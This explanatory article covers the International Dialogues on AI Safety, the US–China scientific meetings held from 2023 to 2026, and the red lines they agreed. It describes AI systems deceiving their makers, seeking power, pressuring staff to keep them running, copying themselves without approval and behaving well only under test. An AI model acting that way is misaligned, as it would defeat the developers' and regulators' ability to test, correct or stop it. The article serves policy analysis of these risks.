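# Loss-of-control red lines in US–China scientific dialogue on AI

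## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of unofficial meetings at which senior Chinese and Western AI scientists discuss the dangers of advanced AI and sign a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the series in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. By April 2026 the group had met five times. Participants signed its best-known statement in Beijing in March 2024. It lists red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval.

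The United States and China are among the leaders in building powerful AI systems, and their governments have a strained relationship. If scientists from both countries agreed on what AI must never do, that might give the governments a starting point. How much it would help depends on which danger the scientists have in mind, since people often use "AI risk" to refer to several different ones.

### Dangers, red lines and kinds of talks

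Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or operators and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a company could lose control of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) without anyone intending it, if the agent copied itself to servers the company cannot reach before the company ordered it to shut down.

Non-state misuse is deliberate harm with AI by criminals, terrorists or individuals acting without a government's authority, such as a gang using an AI model to break into a hospital's computers and shut them down. Participants in the 2026 London meeting used the term "non-state actors" for individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains their full text.

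Rival-state use means one government using AI against another, for example when a navy uses it to find another country's submarines. Warning of this danger means adopting an "adversary framing", in which the other country is the threat. The same skill, such as finding flaws in software, can play a part in all of these dangers. They differ in who intends the harm, and in a loss of control there may be no one who intends it.

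A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should ever have, whoever builds it. The most common example is autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself without human approval and help. Some red lines concern misuse rather than loss of control. For example, the 2024 Beijing list also covers systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction.

Official, or Track 1, dialogues are talks between governments, such as the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. In unofficial, or Track 2, dialogues, private experts speak for themselves. The classic example is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms control. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such meetings, draws on Pugwash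 more than on any other precedent.

IDAIS is a Track 2 dialogue, but the line between private expert and official is less clear on the Chinese side. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American ones, as Soviet participants in Pugwash had, and thought this might limit what they could say. A Chinese scientist's signature may therefore be less purely personal than an American's, but it may also reach further into the government.

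### Organisers, hosts and money

FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation for research on trustworthy AI, organised and facilitated the first meeting, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked on that meeting with FAR.AI, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. Heide, a co-author of the organisers' guide, had studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. McGurk had led an engineering team at Meta.

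At first the Forum was a project of FAR.AI, not a separate legal entity. It began to separate in the second half of 2024, and the two groups announced in FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (1 May 2025) that it was now an independent non-profit. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

The organisers have found one or more partners for each meeting, usually with a base in the host country. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings.

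| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation | A shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, with the Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, with the Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good; preparing for emergencies |
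| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their makers or escape their control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

The exact dates of the first meeting are uncertain. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* gives 31 October 2023, but that is the date of the press release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which says the meeting took place "earlier this month".

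Guest and colleagues describe the dialogues' Beijing partner, the Beijing Academy of AI, as a quasi-government organisation funded by the central government and the city of Beijing, and as one of the leading developers of advanced AI models. They saw no real American equivalent. Meetings the academy hosts are still unofficial, since nobody there negotiates for a state, but it seems very unlikely to host one that the authorities opposed.

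Western philanthropy funds the dialogues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors on grants, lists $580,000 from Tallinn for the Safe AI Forum in its 2024 round and another $500,000 for IDAIS that year. In 2025 it listed $311,000 from Tallinn for Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, which later co-hosted the London meeting. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, reports two grants totaling $1,167,513, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended for the Forum's work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's grants page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Excluding the Oxford grant, these total about $2.7 million, some of which may pay for the Forum's other research. The Forum says it takes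 no money from AI companies.

Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to look for non-partisan funders, citing Pugwash as a warning. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the US because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. A Chinese sceptic could make a similar complaint about IDAIS. None of these donors is hawkish enough on China to prevent such a meeting from working, but Tallinn and Open Philanthropy fund a great deal of work on extreme risks from AI, and funders with that concern will naturally favour a dialogue about loss of control over one about, say, military AI.

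### Who gets invited, and how a statement comes about

No published rule seems to govern invitations. The guide is the nearest thing to one, and it came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the press release on the first meeting. It is general advice, and its authors admitted to limited experience of such events, but Heide signed the first IDAIS statement and went on to run the series. He and his co-authors recommended:

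- mainly people with a technical background in AI, none of them representing a government;
- people who would engage constructively and had good connections to the groups that the organisers hoped to influence;
- participants from third countries, so that the Americans and Chinese would be less inclined to see the event as a contest between the two;
- some balance between newcomers, who widen the network, and returning participants, who come to trust each other.

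Nineteen people signed the 2023 statement, four of whom held posts at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Ten of the nineteen signed again in both Beijing and Venice. The newcomers in those two cities included Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI, and Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland. At least one newcomer, Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator, worked for a government at the time.

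If organisers choose participants for their readiness to cooperate, agreement among those participants is weak evidence of what Chinese or American AI scientists believe in general. It does show that some very senior scientists on both sides will sign the same statement.

The choice of topic raises a similar problem. Guest and colleagues had in mind a dialogue on catastrophes from "misaligned" AI, meaning systems whose aims differ from those their makers intended. They advised against dwelling on military uses of AI because people tend to see national security as zero-sum, whereas an accident might hurt everyone. The subjects in the table suggest that the IDAIS organisers followed this advice. If they did, rival-state use was excluded from the agenda in advance, and the statements cannot show that the same scientists would have failed to agree on it.

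Participants draft the consensus statements at the meetings. In Beijing they spent the first day discussing technical research and possible regulation, which led to the consensus statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.ai, as FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) recounts. In London they drafted and signed the statement over three days. The guide recommends the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and small working groups whenever the full room is stuck. In their own accounts, the organisers name no drafter and mention no dissent. Outsiders cannot know what the signatories dropped to reach agreement.

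### The first statement, October 2023

The organisers released the first text on the eve of the British AI Safety Summit and said one purpose of their meeting was to inform "intergovernmental processes". The text is a little under 500 words in English, but its demands are substantial.

The signatories wanted governments to require registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They said developers of the most advanced models should undergo independent audits of their information security and model safety, and should give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems will behave. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets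 on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

The signatories discussed red lines in a single paragraph and did not list any. They recommended "defining clear red lines" and said that if a system crosses one, its operators must immediately terminate it and all its copies. Governments should cooperate to create and maintain the capacity to do this. Developers of the most advanced models should show regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems will not cross the lines. This puts the burden of proof on developers. Russell said more bluntly in the press release that developers who cannot show that their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy their systems."

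The demand to terminate all copies is hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Once thousands of people hold a copy, no shutdown procedure can reach every one. The 2023 signatories knew that such models existed, since they wanted the copies registered, but they proposed no solution. In London, two and a half years later, the signatories called such releases irreversible and proposed delaying them when testing gives reason to.

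The organisers have not explained why the paragraph calls for red lines without defining any, but their stated purpose for the meeting suggests a reason. They wanted to build "a shared understanding of risks" and lay the foundations for later cooperation. Agreeing that there should be limits, and that somebody must enforce them, is easier than agreeing on where each limit lies, and a first meeting held days before a summit was a poor place to attempt the harder task. There was also a case for settling the principle first, because a list of forbidden behaviours means little until people accept that crossing a line has consequences. The drawback is that governments could endorse the paragraph without committing to anything specific.

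Scientists from the two rival countries were able to agree on more than loss of control from the start, since the same text also includes a warning about non-state misuse. The signatories wrote first that users could easily bypass the safety filters on current systems, and that AI might soon help terrorists to develop weapons of mass destruction. They then described the "serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", and added that even systems that do what their makers intend could destabilise existing institutions. They did not warn about one government using AI against another. The closest they came was a call on governments to "rein in reckless competition", with no country named.

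The Chinese version, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published alongside the English, is if anything firmer. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may pose" an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while the Chinese uses 将 ("will"). In English, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross the red lines, while in Chinese they "must" do so to obtain the regulators' approval. A hurried translation could explain both differences, so they are only weak evidence against any suspicion that the Chinese signatories signed a milder text than their Western colleagues did.

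## What did the scientists agree in Beijing in 2024?

The 2023 signatories had called for red lines but had not specified any. At their meeting in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, the scientists agreed on five. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about 600 words long in English. Roughly a fifth of it sets out the red lines, and most of the rest is a plan for enforcing them. The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it at later meetings.

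Thirteen of the 25 Beijing signatories listed in IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* are from China, up from four for the previous statement, in 2023. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and executives of the AI companies Zhipu AI, ByteDance and RealAI. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the Zhipu and ByteDance signatories had not previously expressed major concerns about the most advanced AI. It also counted British government officials among the signatories, but the organisers' list has none.

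### The five red lines

The last column of this table depends on whether a person must intend the harm for a system to cross the red line. The signatories did not sort the red lines by danger.

| Red line | Words that limit it | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Loss of control |
| Power seeking | "unduly" | Loss of control |
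| Assisting weapon development | "substantially" | Misuse |
| Cyberattacks | "autonomously"; "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Both |
| Deception | "consistently"; "designers or regulators" | Mainly loss of control |

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained its own successor without that approval and help would cross the line. Because the wording is "be able to", a model that could do these things on its own would break the rule even if it had never done them.

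The exception is large, though, because a company may let its models write and test the next model as long as people approve and help. The signatories did not say how much help is enough or whether the person approving has to understand the work. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". Their group included Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who run the dialogues and signed the Beijing text, as well as researchers from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. After a two-day workshop with 20 experts, they recommended that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems by the time AI agents do most of the research and engineering. By their definition, a company has reached that point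 if giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The paper is probably the closest thing to an official interpretation of the red line, though it isn't binding.

By October 2026 the vagueness of "approval" had become a practical problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was one of the Beijing signatories. The paper cites the American company Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, which Anthropic defines as completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

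The Beijing line seems to allow this if read literally, because people approve the work and give some help. On Hadfield's reading it may not, because nobody has to understand what they approve. She and her co-authors want independent auditors to question the responsible staff, who would have to explain their work without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece of work would stop until they had fixed the problem. This reading fits the purpose of the line better, since an approver who understands nothing has no good reason ever to refuse, but the 2024 text requires only approval.

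The signatories also did not say who may approve an AI system copying itself. Someone who steals a model and tells it to do so has given explicit approval, and probably some help. So the red line addresses systems that escape human direction but does little about people who misuse them.

**Power seeking.** "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." This is the only one of the five red lines that depends purely on what a system does. Its scope depends on the word "unduly". A trading program that makes money for its owner gains a kind of influence, and the signatories presumably did not want to ban it. A system that obtained passwords nobody had given it, or pressured an employee into keeping it switched on, would cross the line on almost any reading. There is no standard for cases in between, and no one to judge them. The line also covers only an AI system's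 own power, so a government or company that used an obedient system to increase its own power would not cross it.

**Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. This is a rule about misuse, because a system can break it by doing exactly what its user asks. "Substantially" implies a comparison, most naturally with what the same person could do using textbooks and a search engine, but the signatories named no baseline. Presumably, a model may explain university chemistry but may not guide a novice past the difficult steps in making a nerve agent.

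The red line on weapons refers to "actors", which can include states as well as terrorists and criminals. The two treaties it cites, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, also bind states. Read literally, the line would bar American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories from using AI that substantially helped them to design a warhead. It seems unlikely that the signatories meant this, and neither government would accept it. Still, of the five red lines, this one comes closest to limiting what governments themselves do with AI.

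**Cyberattacks.** The line covers systems that can "autonomously" carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It does not cover an AI system that helps a human hacker who makes the decisions, however much damage follows, or autonomous attacks that do little harm, including most authorised tests of a company's defences. It is unclear how much money counts as "serious", and whether stealing state secrets, which may cost nobody any money, is an equivalent harm. The signatories did not specify who starts the attack, so the line covers both an agent that a criminal releases against a bank and one that attacks the bank against its operator's wishes.

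**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. This does not cover a chatbot that deceives its users, misleads its makers about other subjects, or misleads them only occasionally. The purpose is to protect the tests that the other lines depend on, because a good result is unreliable if a model can hide its abilities during testing. That is mainly a problem of control, but it also affects misuse, since a model could hide what it knows about weapons. The line concerns only deception by the system itself, so a company that lied to a regulator about its model would not cross it.

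### Misuse and loss of control together

Three of the five lines are mainly about loss of control, so this danger arguably had the most weight in Beijing, but the statement also covers misuse. Its second sentence refers to "risks from misuse and loss of control", in that order, and the weapons line would make little sense in a text about loss of control alone. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement as a similar idea, also describes red lines as covering both harmful uses by people and harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

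Some journalists took the text to be mostly about misuse. The Financial Times, in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, introduced the list with bioweapons and cyberattacks. Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, an article for the Chinese state-media site Huanqiu, recalled the Beijing text as a call on the industry to restrain AI so that nobody would abuse it, and compared the restraint to the Monkey King's headband in Chinese legend. Gu presented the 2025 Shanghai statement, by contrast, as the one about control. Both descriptions of the Beijing text are incomplete, but they would be hard to explain if the signatories had agreed only on loss of control.

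One signatory, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and three co-authors called the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" but accepted them as a first step. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* starts from the sequence by which a catastrophe would unfold: something triggers a failure, the system fails, and the failure spreads. It then looks for red lines that would interrupt each stage. It treats deception and power seeking as ways of escaping human oversight, and groups weapons with self-improvement as kinds of research that AI should not pursue on its own. These groups do not follow the division between misuse and loss of control, which suggests that at least some signatories did not think about the list mainly in those terms.

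Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who advises on AI policy and signed the statement, did distinguish between the dangers. In an interview on 19 March 2024, he said that countries had "obvious common interests" in matters such as loss of control. He thought these interests might be a basis for global rules, and that national governments might deal with the ordinary risks of using AI in society. But he also listed misuse by extremist organisations among the things to prevent.

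Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, reported "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). He was referring to the whole list and did not say that the lines on loss of control were easier to agree on than the line on weapons. The organisers have published nothing that shows whether they were.

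### How the signatories wanted to enforce the lines

The signatories wanted every government to start registering AI models and training runs "immediately" once they exceed certain thresholds of capability or compute (the computing power that goes into them), but gave no figures. Registering training runs as well as finished models would alert a government to a dangerous system in time to prevent it, and the signatories wanted governments to have "levers" to restrict such a system's distribution and use. Some Chinese legal scholars had a similar idea. On 16 March 2024, five days after the statement, they published a draft AI law, presumably written mostly before the Beijing meeting, which according to AI Safety in China also contains a duty to register "critical AI systems". The scholars exempted free, open-source models from the law, whereas the 2023 signatories wanted registration to include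 open-source copies.

The plan has one real sanction, which is access to markets. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on global standards for preventing AI systems from crossing the lines.
2. Each country's regulators write these standards into domestic rules.
3. An international audit checks whether a country's rules are good enough.
4. A country whose rules fail loses access to global markets, which presumably means that its companies cannot sell their AI systems abroad.

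The Beijing plan provides for audits of countries, whereas in 2023 the signatories had asked for independent audits of companies. Each government would still police its own companies. Xue Lan compared global rules on AI with those on civil aviation safety, which work in a broadly similar way, with national authorities applying international standards to their own airlines.

Enforcement through market access is attractive because it doesn't need foreign inspectors inside every laboratory. But the United States and China are the two largest economies, so excluding either would be expensive for everyone else, and each would have to let outsiders judge its laws. The signatories did not say who would carry out the audit. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that companies now use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, so rules that apply only at public release don't cover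 the risks that arise before then. Market access has the same weakness, because a company can lose control of a model at home without selling it abroad. If training runs were registered, the government would at least know that the model existed.

The signatories placed the burden of proof on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They mentioned rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do this, but these differ greatly in strength. Testing shows how a system behaved in the situations that the testers thought of, whereas a proof would cover every situation within its assumptions. Nobody has come close to such a proof for a large language model. Stuart Russell, another signatory, has since written with two colleagues that a system's behaviour cannot yet be read from its code and parameters (quoted in Bodkin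 and colleagues). In practice, then, developers must rely on testing. The signatories wanted scientists to turn the lines into workable tests before there was any meaningful risk of crossing them.

Finally, the statement calls on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The 2023 text made the same demand, and not everyone who signed it seems to have meant it literally. Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of AI signed both statements. Later in March 2024 he argued publicly for "at least 10 or 15%", even though he also said that AI might lead to human extinction and that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95% of their research and development costs on safety. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Ya-Qin, who also signed both, had asked for less than a third when speaking for himself. Signing a consensus text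 is therefore weak evidence that someone personally supports each demand in it.

The 2024 plan is milder than its predecessor in one respect. The 2023 signatories wanted operators to terminate any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. The scientists in Beijing defined the lines but dropped that demand. Their plan is almost entirely about preventing crossings and includes almost nothing on how to respond to one, apart from the control that registration would give governments.

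Scientists cannot carry out most of the agreement themselves. Only governments can require registration, make market access conditional on an audit, or set up the multilateral institutions that the signatories wanted for governing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks). One government could start a register alone, but restricting market access needs many governments acting together, and would have little effect without both the United States and China. Yoshua Bengio told the Financial Times that governments "should impose" the red lines.

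Developers could test their models and raise their safety budgets without waiting for a law. The companies whose executives signed did not promise to do either, and Concordia AI pointed out that the statement contains no binding requirements. The scientists themselves could take more modest steps by exchanging visiting researchers, holding conferences and working on the tests.

### The meeting with officials

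According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines statement on the second day, and the discussion focused on the need for international cooperation.

The Financial Times went further and called the officials' presence "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". This view has some merit, since senior Chinese officials don't usually attend a meeting with foreign scientists on a sensitive subject by accident, and the host, the Beijing Academy of AI, is a quasi-government body. Their attendance makes it very unlikely that the leadership objected to the meeting.

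The evidence that Chinese officials endorsed the "outcomes" is thin. The only source for their enthusiasm is the organisers, who had an interest in reporting a warm reception and named no official or ministry. By the organisers' account, the officials arrived after the scientists had settled the text, so they could welcome it without having negotiated or signed it. An official can also be enthusiastic about international cooperation without intending to submit Chinese law to an international audit. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at the British AI Safety Summit, acknowledged in a public speech that AI might exceed human capability in some areas and threaten humanity's common interests. The specific risks he discussed were fake information, privacy leaks and misuse, and AI Safety in China found no new official position in the speech. "Permission" may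 be a better word than "endorsement" for what the scientists received that March.

### What the text leaves out

The signatories did not mention military AI, but the subject was not taboo in China. Five months earlier, in its Global AI Governance Initiative (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*), the Chinese government had asked all countries, and major powers in particular, to be cautious and responsible in developing and using military AI. Xue Lan, one of the signatories, called for a ban on military uses of AI in the same month that he signed the Beijing text. The omission fits the advice in the organisers' guide to avoid military uses, though participants may also have raised the subject and failed to agree.

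The IDAIS statement doesn't mention chips or export controls either. By March 2024 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for well over a year, which was probably the most contentious AI issue between the two countries. The closest the statement came was a sentence about stopping the most dangerous technologies from spreading while letting as many people as possible benefit from AI. An American official could read the first half as support for export controls, and a Chinese official could read the second half as an objection to them.

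The signatories did not name the United States or China, or criticise either country's conduct. The only rivalry they mentioned was the Cold War, which they cited as an example of successful cooperation. They also left out the 2023 call on governments to "rein in reckless competition". The Chinese government had been less tactful in its own initiative, where it opposed using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, a complaint clearly aimed at richer rivals.

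Zeng and colleagues noted that IDAIS had also not addressed AI that helps anyone to surveil, control or manipulate whole populations without their consent, and they proposed a red line against it. Such a line would restrict what governments may do to their own citizens, and it would probably have been much harder to sign in Beijing than a ban on software that copies itself.

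## How did the later statements change the agreement?

The Beijing signatories had promised to add to their red lines at later meetings. The scientists who met in Venice instead worked on enforcing the existing lines, and those in Shanghai concentrated on AI systems that deceive their developers. Those in London focused on criminals and terrorists who use AI, and did not mention red lines.

| Statement | Main danger | Who would cause the harm | Main requests |
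|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | AI systems and the people who use them | Red lines, registration of models, access to markets only for countries that pass an audit |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and misuse, neither in detail | AI systems and malicious users | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Loss of control, especially through deception | AI systems | Safety checks by developers, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
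| London, April 2026 | Non-state misuse: cyberattacks first, then biology | Criminals, terrorists and other private actors | Protection of infrastructure, tests before release, delayed release, restricted access |

### Venice: enforcement and emergencies

The participants in Venice wanted to find ways to enforce the Beijing lines, according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, but they described neither in detail. A writer for the technology news site Futurism complained that they were "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might arise. That is true, but the vagueness matters less than it might seem because the Venice signatories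 referred to the Beijing list of things AI systems must never do.

The signatories called AI safety a "global public good" on the grounds that the risks are global. Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it whether or not they paid for it, and if one person's use leaves no less for others. Countries tend to spend too little on public goods because each hopes the others will pay, but the signatories did not make this argument.

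They also asked states to make safety research a field of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". This was more candid about that competition than anything in the Beijing text. The request was modest, since the United States and China could go on competing over everything else. But safety research is hard to separate from work on capabilities. Testers who want to know whether a model could attack a power grid need to know a good deal about attacking power grids, and neither government is likely to share that knowledge freely.

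**Emergency preparedness.** The Venice signatories planned for responses as well as prevention. They wanted each country to set up an authority that could detect and respond to serious AI incidents. These authorities would then meet in a new international body, which would make sure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures:

- registration of models and disclosure of information about them;
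- reporting of incidents;
- tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger a response;
- contingency plans, including a global one.

The signatories kept the Beijing statement's idea of making market access depend on meeting global standards. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe, but they did not say who would decide which models those are.

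**Safety assurance.** The second proposal was a framework for showing that a system will not cross the red lines. It added "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a line. A model might reach the threshold for autonomous replication when it can rent a server and install software on it, but cannot yet copy itself there. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe, before deploying it. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further, which might catch a dangerous model before its developer uses it internally.

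The scientists in Venice were stricter about testing than those in Beijing. They said testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee the safety of an advanced one. They also wanted monitoring to continue after release, with automatic checks that would shut a model down if it operated in conditions its safety case did not cover.

The recommendations exist in two versions, which differ on what a safety case must show. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), published in the magazine Noema, reproduces a version that requires developers to demonstrate a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner". An archived copy of the official text instead requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, which is much harder to produce. Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to fail because they know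 how often its pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a large language model.

The two versions also set different funding targets. In Noema, the signatories wanted independent funding for safety and verification research to reach a third of AI research and development spending, the same figure as in Oxford and Beijing. In the archived copy, the target is "a significant fraction" of global spending. The archived copy probably reflects the final text, since it comes from the official source. If so, the signatories made the funding target vaguer while making their demand on developers stricter.

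The third proposal was research into ways to verify safety claims made by developers "and potentially other states". The signatories listed independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted these methods to protect confidential information, since neither companies nor governments will open all their records to a rival. A government might, for example, use them to check another country's declarations of its large training runs.

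Of the IDAIS proposals, the Venice statement comes closest to treating a rival government as part of the problem, because its call for verification implies that a government might lie. Still, the signatories were worried that a state might break safety rules, rather than that it might use AI against another state. The statement also mentions chips, a delicate subject that the scientists in Beijing had avoided, but only as a possible tool for building trust.

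Gardels called the result the group's "most substantive consensus so far". As a co-founder of the host institute he had reason to praise it, but the text is more specific than the Beijing statement about which institutions governments should build. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, was the first signatory whom the organisers listed as an employee of a leading American AI developer. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, also signed, though neither signature committed a company to anything.

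### Shanghai: systems that deceive their makers

The Shanghai meeting took place just before the World AI Conference, China's main annual event on AI. The Chinese title of the statement can be translated as "ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human well-being". In the quotation that IDAIS published with the statement, the signatories say that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

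Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on the conference, describes this as the main change. Earlier statements had mostly described the risks as future ones, and Concordia AI thought the new wording suggested a "heightened sense of urgency". Its chief executive, Brian Tse, was one of the signatories, so he knew what they had discussed.

"Capability and propensity" is a stronger claim than capability alone. A model has the capability to disable a monitoring program if it can do so when instructed, and the propensity if it tends to do so without being asked. The signatories saw attempts to undermine control as a present fact, but they described a full loss of control only as a future risk. In the other sentence that Concordia AI quoted, they wrote of growing evidence that "advanced future AI systems" may deceive people and escape human control.

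Deception was one of five red lines in the Beijing statement, but by 2025 it was the subject of a whole statement. This makes sense given the Venice proposals, because early-warning thresholds and safety cases depend on what a developer can learn about a model. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its developer may submit an incorrect safety case in good faith.

According to IDAIS, the signatories supported their claim with several case studies. They asked developers of advanced models to carry out rigorous safety evaluations, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and to monitor their models before and after release. They asked the international community to establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also asked researchers to develop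 systems that are "Safe-by-Design", meaning safe from the start.

The second request may change what a red line is. Most of the Beijing lines concern what a system is able to do, whereas the requested lines concern what it does, and Concordia AI calls them "behavioral". The Beijing line on autonomous replication forbids the ability itself, but under a behavioural rule the developer would cross the line only when the model made a copy of itself. This is more lenient towards developers and probably easier to verify, since an inspector can look for evidence of something that has happened. However, that evidence comes too late to prevent the event, which is a serious drawback if a system has escaped control. Neither the organisers nor Concordia AI reported which actions the signatories wanted to forbid.

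The 2023 signatories had already warned that AI might escape human control and asked for coordinated global action. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, a news report on Andrew Yao's views, therefore exaggerates when it presents the Shanghai text as the first global call to keep AI systems under human control. The Shanghai text's claim about present systems was newer.

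Neither summary of the Shanghai statement mentions misuse. The narrower subject more likely reflects the organisers' choice of topic than reluctance among the Chinese participants to discuss misuse. At the World AI Conference a few days later, Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The academy is a state-affiliated research body that helps set Chinese AI standards, and two of its staff, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, had signed the Shanghai statement.

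### London: people who misuse AI

Nine months later, nearly everything in the London statement concerned people who would deliberately misuse AI. The signatories argued that AI lowers the "floor", meaning that people need less skill to do harm, and raises the "ceiling", meaning that the most capable people can do more harm than before. They worried that AI agents would carry out a criminal's instructions faster and on a larger scale than the criminal could alone, whereas the concern in Shanghai had been that agents might act against their makers.

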